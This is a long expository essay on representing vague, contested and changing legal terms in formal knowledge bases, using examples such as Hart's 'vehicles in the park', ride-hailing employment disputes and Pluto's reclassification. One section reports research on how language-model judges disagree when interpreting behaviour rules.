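Vehicle(x) ∧ InPark(x)  →  Forbidden(x)
```

Suppose that the park allows whatever this rule doesn't forbid. The encoder then has to decide what to do about `Vehicle`, and could try any of these:

```
Threshold:      a vehicle is anything with wheels that weighs over 100 kg
Decided cases:  a car is a vehicle; a moped is a vehicle; a child's tricycle is not
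Human answer:   ask the user whether x is a vehicle
Definitions:    broad   = made to carry people or goods
                motor   = made to carry people or goods, with an engine
                mobile  = the same as motor, and able to drive away
```

With the set of definitions, the program reaches a conclusion only if all three definitions lead to it. The four encodings give these results:

| Encoding | Car | Bicycle | War-memorial truck |
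|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Decided cases | Forbidden | No answer | No answer |
| Human answer | Forbidden | Depends on the user | Probably forbidden |
| Set of definitions | Forbidden | No answer | No answer |

They all classify the car correctly. The threshold always gives an answer, but it bans heavy powered wheelchairs and allows helicopters that land on skids. *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), a set of Pomona College course notes, uses wheelchairs and helicopters to explain why Hart's critics doubted that one can separate what a law is from what it ought to be.

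Legislatures routinely set thresholds, such as the 35 km/h speed limit, but an encoder who picks 100 kg has made a new rule without the authority to do so. Trevor Bench-Capon and Marek Sergot, who had led the work on the Nationality Act, discussed this in the 1980s. In *Open Texture and Argumentation*, Bench-Capon recalls that their example was a benefit for pensioners whose homes are "hard to heat". A programmer could substitute a sharp test, such as the size of the heating bill, but a court might well decide cases differently. They were also scornful of fuzzy logic, under which a home might be hard to heat to degree 0.7, because they saw no sensible way to determine the numbers.

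Joosten and Montoya García have a related worry that a program can take away officials' discretion by turning a pattern in their decisions into a fixed rule, which lawyers call "fettering". Officials with discretion are supposed to consider each case individually, even if their decisions follow a pattern.

A list of decided cases has more authority, but it covers only the cases on it. The logician John Horty has a method for extending such a list, and *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) applies it to the rule against vehicles in the park. Suppose a court held that a moped is a vehicle because it has a motor and can reach dangerous speeds, even though people ride it for fun. The court has ranked danger above recreation, so a later court must treat a motorised scooter as a vehicle for the same reasons. It must let in a child's tricycle, because there is no reason to ban it. But if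 someone drives an ambulance into the park, the later court may decide either way, because the earlier court did not weigh emergencies.

Horty's method probably doesn't settle whether the bicycle counts as a vehicle, because the bicycle can go dangerously fast but has no motor, and no court has considered speed alone. It doesn't settle whether the truck counts either, because no court has considered commemoration.

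Heydari and Leowald expect the open area to shrink as courts decide more cases. This must often be true, but one of their own examples shows that a higher court can reopen a question that seemed settled. A US appeals court treated it as settled that a dredge was not a "vessel", because an earlier decision had said the same of a similar construction platform. In 2005 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling and held that the dredge was a vessel. An encoder also has to work out the reason for each decision, which judges don't always make clear. If the moped decision rested on noise, for example, the scooter might be allowed after all.

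A program that asks the user whether a term applies leaves the user to decide where the term's boundary lies. Bench-Capon and Visser, in *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems*, point out that the Nationality Act program treats all such questions alike, so a program of this kind would handle "showed good cause for a late claim" the same way as "is over 65". Two park wardens can then give opposite answers about the same bicycle, and the program will accept both.

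The truck causes a different problem. A warden asked whether it is a vehicle will honestly say yes, and the program will ban the memorial. The encoder could ask instead whether it is a vehicle *for the purposes of this rule*, but then the warden would be answering nearly the whole legal question and the program would add almost nothing. Users also can't answer such a question with legal authority from common sense alone. Bench-Capon imagines courts having decided that any home with an occupant over eighty counts as hard to heat, which a user could hardly guess by looking at the windows.

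### True on every admissible definition

The set of definitions is based on supervaluation, an idea from the philosophy of vagueness. A vague word can be made precise in many ways, and a definition is admissible if it is consistent with everything that is settled about the word. A claim counts as true if it is true on every admissible definition, false if it is false on every one, and neither otherwise.

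This is better than recording "unknown" next to the bicycle, because some conclusions follow however the question is settled. Suppose the park has a second rule, that visitors must push anything on wheels that is not a vehicle, and someone rides a bicycle through the park. The rider has broken the first rule if the bicycle is a vehicle, and the second if it isn't. "The rider broke a rule" is therefore true on all three definitions, although which rule was broken depends on the definition. A program that had recorded only "unknown" could not draw this conclusion. A court might still be unable to convict, as with the earlier example of someone who has certainly committed either crime X or crime Y.

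Supervaluation deals with the sorites paradox in the same way. Every admissible definition of "child" sets a last day of childhood, so it is true that there is a last day, and the claim that nobody stops being a child from one day to the next is false. Yet it is not true of any particular day that it is the last. Many philosophers find this hard to accept.

A bigger difficulty for an encoder is deciding which definitions are admissible. The broad definition of a vehicle covers prams, and someone could reasonably say that this disqualifies it. But if the encoder removes it for that reason, both remaining definitions exclude bicycles, so the program goes from giving no answer about bicycles to concluding that they are definitely allowed.

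The boundary of "admissible" is as hard to draw as the boundary of "vehicle". Dusk is a borderline case between day and night, but it is also unclear when dusk begins. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. *Can vagueness cut out at any order* describes a framework for it that Timothy Williamson devised and that supervaluationists can also use. In this framework, each definition has its own range of admissible alternatives, and a claim is "definitely" true if it holds on all of them.

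For example, suppose the alternatives to each cut-off age for childhood are all the cut-offs within a year of it. With a cut-off of 18, a girl of sixteen and a half is definitely a child, because she is below every cut-off from 17 to 19. With a cut-off of 17, she is not definitely a child, because 16 is now among the alternatives. So with a cut-off of 18, she is definitely a child, but not definitely definitely a child. Each time the encoder adds another "definitely", the age limit drops by another year, and the meaning of "child" doesn't determine where the encoder should stop.

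A practical alternative is to use only the interpretations that people have put forward. *An Abductive Theory of Legal Issues* (Gordon, 1990) defines a case as clear, roughly, if the known interpretations of the law settle it and don't lead to opposite results. The law is underdetermined if no interpretation settles the case, and overdetermined if interpretations lead to opposite results. In the truck case, the law is overdetermined because the rule forbids the truck if read literally, but not if read according to its purpose.

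A court can gather the known interpretations from judgments and textbooks, which avoids the question of what is admissible. But a new interpretation can still change the result of a clear case. Gordon describes lower courts that apply a rule literally and are overruled by a higher court that finds an implied exception. The case is clear both before and after the higher court's ruling, but the results are opposite. Before Fuller thought of the truck memorial, an encoder might well have listed only the broad and motor definitions of "vehicle". The program would then have treated the memorial as clearly banned, just like cars. *Formalizing multiple interpretation of legal knowledge* concludes that such a program should not be fully automatic, because it would be limited to interpretations that its programmers had anticipated.

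### Reasons for and against

Bench-Capon and Sergot's own proposal was to write rules for both sides. In the park, some of them might be:

```
HasEngine(x)     →  Vehicle(x)
FixedInPlace(x)  →  ¬Vehicle(x)
```

The truck has an engine and is fixed to a pedestal, so the program derives both that it is a vehicle and that it isn't. Each derivation is an argument that a lawyer could make in court, so the contradiction is not the disaster it would be in mathematics. The status "both" shows the user that the question is arguable. Bench-Capon and Sergot left the user to choose the better argument, at least until someone could tell a computer what makes an argument persuasive.

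This suits the way courts work, since a judge also hears both sides and then decides. It also makes the choice more visible than a threshold does. But someone has to think of the reasons, and neither of these rules applies to a bicycle, so the program produces no reasons for either side.

Researchers have since made some progress on persuasiveness. Bench-Capon discusses *Pierson v. Post*, an American case about a man who was hunting a fox with hounds when someone else killed and took it. Most of the judges wanted a clear rule about who owns a wild animal, and they found for the man who had killed the fox. A dissenting judge cared more about encouraging fox hunting, which he considered socially useful. Programs can now represent each argument with the value it serves and work out which arguments win under a given ranking of values. The programs don't determine the ranking, and people disagree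 about it.

### Checking the structure of an argument

Heydari and Leowald want to prove what can be proved about a legal argument and leave the open terms to judgment. A language model would translate the law into a formal language based on Catala, and a small checking program, similar to Lean's kernel, would accept or reject the result. The program could confirm that a filing deadline follows from the encoded rules, but for an open term it could confirm only that the argument has all the required parts and that they fit together.

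Heydari and Leowald's main example of an open term comes from US constitutional law. Congress can regulate activities that substantially affect commerce between states, and they split the Supreme Court's test for this into five questions. Is the activity economic? Does the statute apply only to conduct with some link to interstate movement? Did Congress make findings about the effect on commerce? Is the causal link too remote? Is the subject traditionally left to the states? The language model must mark each answer as supporting federal power, opposing it or neutral, and give a reason. The checker rejects an argument that skips a question or takes the questions in the wrong order, but it doesn't determine whether an activity such as growing marijuana at home is "economic".

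A check like this could catch omissions. One of the three people who encoded the Australian fair-dealing rules left out the duty to consider a list of matters, and a checker that required an entry for each matter would have flagged the gap. The check would also show a reviewer where the encoder had used judgment. People can agree fairly well on where judgment will be needed. *The challenge of open-texture in law* (2024) reports that annotators who marked the open-textured words in legal texts reached an average agreement of 0.7, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But Fuller's truck and the sheriff's arrest of the mail carrier show that even a word that looks perfectly clear can cause trouble.

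The structure of a legal test can also be open to interpretation. Heydari and Leowald's checker treats a statute as failing if the activity isn't economic, whatever the answers to the other four questions. Yet in *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Supreme Court said it did not need to adopt a categorical rule against adding up the effects of noneconomic activity. Heydari and Leowald also require that if the link to interstate movement supports federal power, the argument should have ended earlier, under a separate heading. The link can therefore never count in favour of the statute within the five-question test, so it is odd to include it there. A checker with these rules would reject some arguments that a judge might accept.

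Heydari and Leowald acknowledge that a formalisation may encode the wrong rule, and suggest testing it against worked examples from legal commentaries. They present a design that they have not yet compared with other legal AI systems. Even if the design works as intended, a bad reason for calling an activity "economic" could pass the check as easily as a good one.

### If there is an answer to find

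Williamson thinks that vague words have exact boundaries that speakers can't discover, a position he calls the epistemic view in *What makes it a heap?* (1996). On this view, a person stops being a child on a precise day, and a precise number of grains makes a heap. This sounds incredible, but it lets him keep ordinary logic, in which every claim is either true or false. In that logic, if it is false that one day never makes a difference, then some day does make a difference.

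Timothy Williamson argues that nobody can find the boundary because knowledge needs a margin for error. Suppose that childhood ends after exactly 5,114 days. Someone who calls a person of 5,113 days a child is right. But the boundary depends on how everyone uses the word, and very slightly different usage would have put it a few days earlier. The speaker would probably still have called that person a child, and would have been wrong. The speaker is therefore right only by luck, and doesn't know that the person is a child.

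Critics ask how people's loose habits in using a word could fix its boundary at one particular day. Seminar notes from NYU mention Williamson's answer to one version of this objection, which is that the word doesn't apply if the facts about usage are evenly balanced. To use this as a rule for hard cases, an encoder would have to know that usage was evenly balanced, and on Williamson's view they couldn't know that near the boundary.

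If Williamson is right, an exact base for vague words exists in principle, because one of all the definitions an encoder might list is correct and the rest are mistakes. But his theory implies that nobody could identify the correct one, so the encoder should still keep several definitions and rely only on conclusions that hold under all of them, as a supervaluationist would. Knowing the exact boundary of the English word "vehicle" would not solve Fuller's problem either, since the truck is not a borderline case.

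Hart thought that when the rules run out, judges have to make new law. Ronald Dworkin replied that the law also contains principles, which usually point to a right answer even in hard cases. He relied heavily on *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a young man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under his will. The New York statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let him inherit, because nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin thought the judges were applying existing law. A judge who follows him would look for the interpretation that best fits and justifies the legal system as a whole, and might well conclude that a rule meant to keep the park quiet and safe does not apply to the truck, which is a monument.

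Dworkin's view would help an encoder a little by giving a reason to reject some definitions that the wording allows. As Gordon notes, Dworkin might find a case clear where Hart would see a gap. But Dworkin's view makes the knowledge base as a whole harder to write. An encoder who follows Hart can finish the core of the park rule and mark the rest as open. For Dworkin, a principle from anywhere in the law might change what the rule requires, so no rule is finished until someone has worked out how all the principles bear on it and how much each one weighs. Dworkin gave this job to Hercules, an imaginary judge with superhuman learning and patience.

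Heydari and Leowald reply to Dworkin that people can interpret first and encode the result afterwards. That works for a single rule that lawyers have already argued about, but people must then do the hardest part of the work before encoding begins. It also requires the interpreters to agree. Two judges who both accept Dworkin's method can rank safety, remembrance and the plain wording of a rule differently, and each will be convinced that the other is wrong.

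## Terms whose meaning people dispute

Most people hesitate when asked whether a bicycle is a vehicle, but hardly anyone involved hesitates over whether a driver for a ride-hailing app is an employee of the company that runs it. The company is sure that she isn't, and the drivers' union is sure that she is. Both can give reasons, and they may agree on every fact about how she works.

One side considers the driver clearly an employee, and the other considers her clearly not one. Open texture can start such a dispute, as it did here, because the people who wrote older definitions of employment hadn't anticipated apps. But once people have taken sides, treating "employee" as merely vague and recording the answer as "unclear" describes neither side's view.

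### Gallie's conditions

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in "Essentially Contested Concepts", a lecture from 1956, that people can dispute some concepts forever without anyone being confused. Democracy was one of his examples. Calling a country democratic credits it with an achievement that has several parts: a majority can remove the government, any citizen can rise to lead it, and people take an active part in politics. Citizens can reasonably disagree about how much each part counts. What democracy requires can also change with unpredictable circumstances. Each side knows that others weigh the parts differently, and defends its own use of the word against theirs.

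Gallie saw that simple confusion, in which people use one word for different things, might also meet these five conditions, so he added two more. All sides must trace their use of the word to an exemplar, an original example whose authority they accept. It must also be plausible that their competition helps to sustain or improve what the exemplar achieved.

Critics have objected that these additions don't distinguish a dispute over one concept from a confusion of several. Gallie's exemplar for democracy was a long tradition of demands, revolts and reforms directed against inequality. Almost anyone can claim to continue such a loose tradition, including people who are talking about different things. Ancient Athens would be a more definite exemplar, but many democrats would reject it because Athenians kept slaves and gave women no vote. Critics also object that one must decide what democracy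 is before judging whether the competition is improving it.

"Employee" doesn't meet the first of Gallie's conditions, since calling someone an employee isn't really praise. His conditions therefore exclude many of the disputes that someone encoding laws will face.

### Arguing about how to use a word

A simpler test is to have both sides define their terms and see whether they stop arguing. If one person meant a river bank and the other meant a bank that lends money, they will stop. But the company and the union already know each other's definitions, and they keep arguing.

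In 2013, David Plunkett and Tim Sundell offered an explanation of how two speakers can disagree even when what each says is true in their own sense of a word. One of their examples is an argument about whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. Suppose both speakers know everything relevant about the horse, but one uses "athlete" only for humans and the other uses it for any outstanding competitor in a sport. Each is pressing the other to adopt their use of the word, and the choice affects who gets honoured as an athlete. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation. The speakers carry it on by using the word, usually without mentioning that they are discussing it.

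One objection is that speakers would deny they were arguing about words and insist they were arguing about horses or employment. Plunkett and Sundell reply that people needn't be able to describe what they are doing in a conversation. Another possibility is that both sides use the word with the same meaning, and one side is mistaken about what it is. This is quite plausible in court, where both lawyers claim to be explaining what "employee" means in the same statute.

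Whoever encodes a dispute over the word "employee" must decide whether the two sides share a meaning or are negotiating one. If they share a meaning, the base needs one symbol for the word, and at least one side has a false rule. If they are negotiating, the encoder can give each sense its own symbol, which removes the contradiction. But the base must then also represent the question the two sides care about, which is whose sense the minimum-wage law should use.

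### How often speakers disagree

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count the concepts that Americans attach to ten common animal words and the names of ten politicians. They recruited 1,799 people online and gave each of them one target, such as "finch". Each person answered 36 questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" and saw every question twice, giving the same answer 88% of the time. A statistical model then grouped people with similar answers. The model was weighted toward a small number of groups and allowed for people sometimes contradicting themselves.

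The model found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. Using a formula that ecologists apply to species they haven't observed, the researchers estimated that the whole population might contain up to about 50 groups for some targets. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?", gave similar numbers.

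Many of these differences wouldn't matter to an encoder. Two people who disagree about whether seals are graceful will still point to the same animals. It is more worrying that participants misjudged how many others shared their views. They tended to expect about two-thirds of people to agree with them, however many really did, and most believed they were in the majority even when almost nobody shared their answer. An encoder could easily make the same mistake about how readers understand a statute.

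Studies of inference are closer to what a rule has to capture, because they ask whether one sentence follows from another. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, sampled 500 pairs of sentences from five existing collections and asked 50 people per pair to mark on a sliding scale how likely the second sentence was, given the first. For 20% of the pairs, the answers formed a substantial second cluster, whereas carelessness alone should have spread them around a single value. Such clusters also helped predict answers that the researchers had set aside. In one of these pairs, the answer depended on whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully.

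People disagreed more when they had more context. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed some raters single words, others whole sentences, and others a full paragraph, and the variance of their answers rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. For example, people who saw only the words mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve a picnic. Among those who read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group decided that it ruled out a picnic, and a smaller group still thought there might or might not be one. Tiredness may explain part of the increase, since paragraphs take more effort to read.

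For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), Nie, Zhou and Bansal collected 100 answers for each of several thousand items. One item describes a person gliding with a huge parachute attached to them. Fifty people thought it followed that the person was "falling to safety with the parachute", and the other 50 thought this might or might not be true. The researchers had chosen items of this type because only three of five earlier annotators had agreed on them, so the results don't show how common such splits are in general.

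People can disagree about whether a conclusion follows even when they agree on what the sentences mean. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) distinguishes two causes of disagreement. In one, people understand the sentences in the same way and see that the conclusion is only probable, but some count that as a "yes" and others don't. In the other, they read the sentences differently, and each reading gives a definite answer.

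Confidence ratings give some idea of whether people disagree because they are unsure or because they are fairly sure of different answers. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had five people judge each of 225 items twice, first from a written caption and then from the photograph it described. With the photograph, disagreement rose for 85 items and fell for 63. When people split three to two, they still rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 6, compared with 5.4 when they were unanimous. Many of them were apparently fairly sure of different answers after looking at the same picture.

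### Rules written for AI models

AI companies write rules for how their models should behave, and often use another model to judge whether an answer complies. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 56 rules adapted from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Five open models judged real chatbot conversations against each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of them.

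This isn't quite as bad as it sounds, because a conversation lacks a consensus if even one of the five models dissents. If each model strayed from the common answer at random 13% of the time, half of the conversations would have no consensus.

The researchers also had a model reword five rules that produced a lot of disagreement. To test the new versions, they told a single judge model to read each rule in twelve ways, based on legal principles of interpretation. The disagreement almost vanished. One rule had required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and the new version required them not to "promote or condone" either. This changes the meaning substantially, although most of the human reviewers did not think so. A bread recipe does nothing to discourage torture, so it arguably breaks the original rule but clearly complies with the new one. The rewording seems to have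 produced agreement partly by removing the duty to oppose torture and slavery.

*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives another reason not to treat agreement as success. The study broke regulations into separate conditions and asked four models which ones a fixed check could settle. For example, if a firm must disclose any "material" conflict of interest within three business days, a fixed check can settle whether it met the deadline, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgment. The models disagreed on 65% of the conditions from the EU AI Act. Instructions with a decision procedure and worked examples made the models agree more often, but accuracy was 57.7% with them and 88.8% without. These accuracy figures are somewhat uncertain because a language model supplied the reference answers for the real regulations.

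In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests that bring a company's principles into conflict. They used language models to write over 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and their answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of them.

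The researchers then had three models judge answers from five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. On randomly chosen requests, a majority of the judges found fault with all five answers 1.1% of the time. On requests where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with each other, this rose to 5.1%. Some of these cases came from conflicts between rules. One rule was to assume that users have good intentions and another was to avoid enabling harm, so when a request might be legitimate research or dangerous, a judge could fault a model for either complying or refusing.

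Other disputes were about what a word means. A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and an OpenAI model wrote one. OpenAI's o3, acting as a judge, accepted it because it contained no falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet, another judge, faulted it on the grounds that an accurate curriculum can't omit such well-established theories. Each pair of the three judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers. The researchers examined the disagreements and found that most came from different interpretations of the rules, not oversights.

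A single model can also give conflicting judgments about the same conversation. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six models 57 rules simplified from the Model Spec, sometimes one at a time and sometimes all together. In one conversation, a chatbot told a user that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it was given that rule alone, but found no violation of any rule when it was given the whole set.

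The verdict on the set conflicted with the separate verdicts in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules, and in 40% to 80% with all 57. Some of this increase is expected, because a single false alarm makes the separate verdicts add up to a violation. If a judge wrongly flagged each rule just 1% of the time, independently, 57 rules would produce at least one false alarm in 44% of conversations. But false alarms don't explain the whole increase, because in each model about two-thirds or more of the rules showed a significant shift, almost always towards leniency in the full set.

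Lawyers also read a provision in light of those around it, but they usually have to say so and defend the result. The Model Spec ranks its rules, as legal systems do, but Liao and colleagues found that the inconsistency remained when they included the ranking. They also tried training a judge so that its verdict on the full set of rules matched its verdicts on single rules. They note that the judge could equally well be trained in the other direction, so somebody has to decide which reading is intended.

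Developers can use such disagreements to find passages that need rewriting. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a process in which models from several vendors judge the same conversations. An AI tool traces each disagreement to a section of the rules and drafts a correction, which a person reviews. More detail helps with some cases. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026), a model audited 37,286 moderation decisions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit. Given only the titles of the forum's rules, it classed 18.2% of the decisions as ambiguous. Adding short descriptions reduced this to 8.8%, but adding the remaining detail reduced it only to 7.4%. Extra text can fill a gap the writers overlooked, but it is less likely to help two people who understand a passage equally well and want it to mean different things.

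### Storing both sides' rules

Suppose that Dana drives for a ride-hailing app. She chooses her hours, may refuse any ride, and does the work that the company sells to its customers. Nobody disputes these facts. The company and the union have these rules, simplified from two definitions that have both had legal force in California:

```
Company:  ChoosesHours(x) ∧ MayRefuse(x)  →  ¬Employee(x)
Union:    DoesCoreWork(x)                 →  Employee(x)

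Shared:   Employee(x)                     →  MinimumWage(x)
          Employee(x)                     →  AccidentCover(x)
          ¬Employee(x)                    →  AccidentCover(x)
```

Both sides accept that employees have a right to the minimum wage. They also agree that drivers are insured against accidents at work whether they are employees, whom the state's scheme covers, or contractors, for whom the company buys a policy. Someone encoding the dispute could combine both sides' rules, keep only the rules they share, or give each side its own context, like Cyc's microtheories. The table shows the status of three claims under each method.

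| Method | Dana is an employee | She has a right to the minimum wage | She has accident cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rules pooled | Both | Claim only | Claim only |
| Shared rules only | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Company's context | Negation only | Neither | Claim only |
| Union's context | Claim only | Claim only | Claim only |

Pooling preserves every conclusion that either side can reach. In ordinary logic, a contradiction between the two sides would let one prove anything. Alglave and Cousot's closure avoids this by applying only the rules that somebody has written down. But the pooled base also concludes that Dana has a right to the minimum wage, and the status of that claim doesn't show that it depends on one side's disputed rule. A payroll program that queried only wages would apply the union's position without anyone noticing.

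Keeping only the shared rules avoids taking sides, but it loses the conclusion that Dana has accident cover, which nobody disputes. Each side derives that conclusion from a different disputed claim. In ordinary logic it would still follow, because Dana either is or isn't an employee and has cover in both cases. A closure can't reach it this way, since it applies a rule only after establishing the rule's premises.

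Separate contexts keep each side's reasoning intact, and one can still look for conclusions that hold in both, such as the accident cover. But, as in Cyc, there is no longer a single answer. The contexts also don't record that the two sides conflict, so a program can't distinguish a dispute from a difference between two countries' laws.

An argumentation framework does record the conflict. Phan Minh Dung introduced these frameworks in 1995. Each consists of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. Here the company argues from Dana's freedom to choose her hours, the union argues from her core work, and the two arguments attack each other. A set of arguments is defensible if its members don't attack each other and the set counterattacks everything that attacks it. Dana's case has two largest defensible sets, each containing one side's argument. A cautious reasoner accepts neither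 argument, while a bolder one may choose either set.

Accident cover is still a difficult case here. It follows from both sets of arguments, but no single argument for it belongs to both, so whether to accept it depends on whether one requires a shared argument or only a shared conclusion. Later systems such as ASPIC+ build arguments from rules and can rank them. As with defeasible logic, someone must choose the ranking, and a new argument can overturn an old conclusion.

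*Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (Robaldo and Pozzato, 2024) gives the example of a building that is on fire during a sandstorm. The fire creates a duty to leave, and the storm creates a duty to stay. Standard deontic logic, a logic of duties and permissions, treats these duties as contradictory, although the situation is possible and the people inside will have to break one of them. Conflict-tolerant deontic logics accept both duties.

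These logics have to give up some ordinary reasoning. Many no longer combine two duties into a single duty to do both, since a duty to leave and a duty to stay would then become a duty to leave and stay. But people often need to combine duties. If a company must either deduct Dana's tax or report her earnings, and it must not deduct her tax, it should follow that the company must report her earnings, and this inference combines two duties. Robaldo and Pozzato also object that in nearly all of these logics a conflict looks like any other consistent pair of statements. Their system labels each conflict, so that software could eventually report it to a legislature.

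"Dana is an employee" still contradicts "Dana is not an employee". To avoid the contradiction, the encoder would have to rewrite the dispute as one about what the company should do. The union claims the company must treat Dana as an employee, and the company claims it may decline. Robaldo and Pozzato count this as a one-sided conflict, because the company would violate the duty by using its permission but wouldn't violate the permission by doing its duty. If Plunkett and Sundell are right, this version may be closer to the real argument than the original. But it no longer contains the claim that Dana is an employee, so any rule that requires that claim won't apply.

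### When an authority decides

The company must either pay Dana as an employee or not, so eventually someone with authority has to choose. In 2019, California's legislature adopted a test close to the union's definition, under which a worker is normally an employee unless the work falls outside the company's usual business and other conditions are met. The ride-hailing companies then sponsored a ballot measure, Proposition 22, which voters approved in November 2020. It makes app-based drivers independent contractors if they can choose their hours, refuse rides and work for competitors. Someone encoding Californian law can now record the company's rule and cite Proposition 22 as its source.

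The vote settled what the company must do, but it gave the union no reason to change its view that the law *should* treat drivers as employees. Opponents challenged the measure, and California's Supreme Court upheld it in 2024. The court considered only whether voters had the power to pass it, not whether their idea of employment was better.

A decision also applies only within the authority's jurisdiction. In 2021, the UK Supreme Court held that Uber's drivers were "workers", a category in British law that includes some people who aren't employees but still have a right to the minimum wage. This combination is lawful in Britain because Parliament created the category, although in the pooled base it looked like an accident of mixing two sides' rules. A base that covers both places still needs separate contexts, each labeled with its authority.

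As He and colleagues explain, legislators may leave a term ambiguous so that each faction can vote for the meaning it prefers. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ambiguity wins public support. It scored statements from online consultations in Taiwan and Austria by how much simulated readers disagreed about what each statement would allow. The more ambiguous statements did not attract more support across opposing groups. In a separate British experiment, fewer people strongly agreed with ambiguous statements, and opposition hardly changed. Legislators bargaining over a bill may behave differently from people voting on short statements online. The simulated readers are also only a rough substitute for real ones. In a test on university speech policies, their disagreement had a correlation of 0.48 with that of human readers.

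If the legislature leaves a disputed word undefined, courts usually have to settle its meaning case by case, though they can also strike the law down. In *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971), the US Supreme Court struck down an ordinance against gathering on a pavement in a way that was "annoying" to passers-by, because people differ so much in what annoys them.

Standards bodies have less power, since their definitions matter only to those who adopt them. In 2006, the International Astronomical Union voted that a planet must orbit the Sun, be roughly round and have cleared its orbit of other bodies. Pluto fails the last requirement. Some planetary scientists still call it a planet, because they care about an object's geology and think planets should be defined by their roundness. An encoder can rely on the vote to list the official planets, but also needs those scientists' definition to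 interpret their papers.

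## Rules and meanings that change

In August 2006, astronomers voted for a definition of a planet that excluded Pluto. Every reference book that listed nine planets was then out of date, although Pluto's size and orbit had not changed. Alglave and Cousot's definition of a knowledge base includes a date, t, so that the accepted facts and rules can differ from one day to the next. The date is needed because the world can change, the rules can change, or, as with Pluto, the meaning of a word can change.

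When Elizabeth II died on 8 September 2022, Charles III became king because of the rules of succession, which did not themselves change.

Before 1 January 2025, German law required a tenant who objected to an eviction notice on grounds of hardship to send a signed letter. An email is now enough. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) uses this amendment as a test question for language models.

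The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate "because of sex". For decades, most federal appeals courts held that this didn't protect gay employees. In June 2020, in *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the Supreme Court held that it does, although Congress had not changed those words.

*Release Early, Release Often* (2015), a paper about vocabularies on the web, treats a concept's meaning as a label, a set of defining properties, and the set of things the concept covers. Elizabeth's death changed who "the British monarch" covers. The 2006 vote changed the defining properties of "planet", which changed what the term covers. A program that compares only the lists of members before and after will find a difference for both terms, but can't detect that only "planet" has a new definition.

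A new definition is easy to miss when the label stays the same. In release 2.64 of LOINC, a set of codes for medical tests and documents, the code 18682-5 stood for an ambulance claim attachment. By release 2.75 it stood for an emergency medicine note from an ambulance, according to *The Necessity of Interoperability to Uncover the Full Potential of Digital Health*. A hospital that upgraded without checking its old records would have changed the meaning of those records.

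### Which date counts

Prior and colleagues also use an invented case from March 2017, in which a German police officer stops a driver who smells of alcohol. The officer orders a blood sample without asking the judge on duty. This was unlawful, because the police then needed a judge's order unless delay would endanger the investigation. On 24 August 2017 an amendment removed this requirement for certain traffic offences, so the same order would have been lawful that September. A rule base needs the date to get both answers:

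```
TrafficOffence(x) ∧ Date(x) ≥ 24 August 2017   →  PoliceMayOrder(x)
DelayEndangersInvestigation(x)                 →  PoliceMayOrder(x)
```

If a programmer had added the new rule without its date, the program would now approve the order from March.

Courts usually apply the law in force when the relevant events happened, a principle called non-retroactivity. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Chinese court deciding a dispute in 2023 about a guarantee from 2016. China's Civil Code came into force in 2021, but the older law may still govern the guarantee. The newer law can apply as an exception, for instance when it fills a gap in the older one or better protects the parties' rights. Someone therefore has to work out which event matters and whether an exception applies before looking up the right version of the law.

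Legislatures sometimes change the law retroactively, as Parliament did after the Roehrig ruling on children of EU citizens. In 2022, the Home Office would have said that one of those children was a British citizen in 2005. The High Court's ruling in January 2023 implied that the child was not, but since the Act, the child again counts as having been a citizen in 2005. The claim therefore needs its own date, 2005, in addition to the date t of the rules used to judge it. Alglave and Cousot's format allows this because a claim can mention any date.

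Alglave and Cousot also define a stale source. Suppose a system took a claim from a source when the exact base derived the claim and not its negation. The source is stale if the system still relies on it for that claim, but the exact base now derives only the negation, both, or neither. A source can become stale without containing a mistake. A 2024 guide that tells German tenants to send a signed letter was right about 2024. The passport app can have the same problem with its own records. If the user edits the form after it passes its checks, the message that it passed still means the same thing but no longer shows that the form is ready.

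The definition is clear, but applying it requires today's exact knowledge base, which someone reading an old guide doesn't have. In practice, people use a substitute, such as checking whether the legislature has amended the section since the guide came out.

### What an event leaves unchanged

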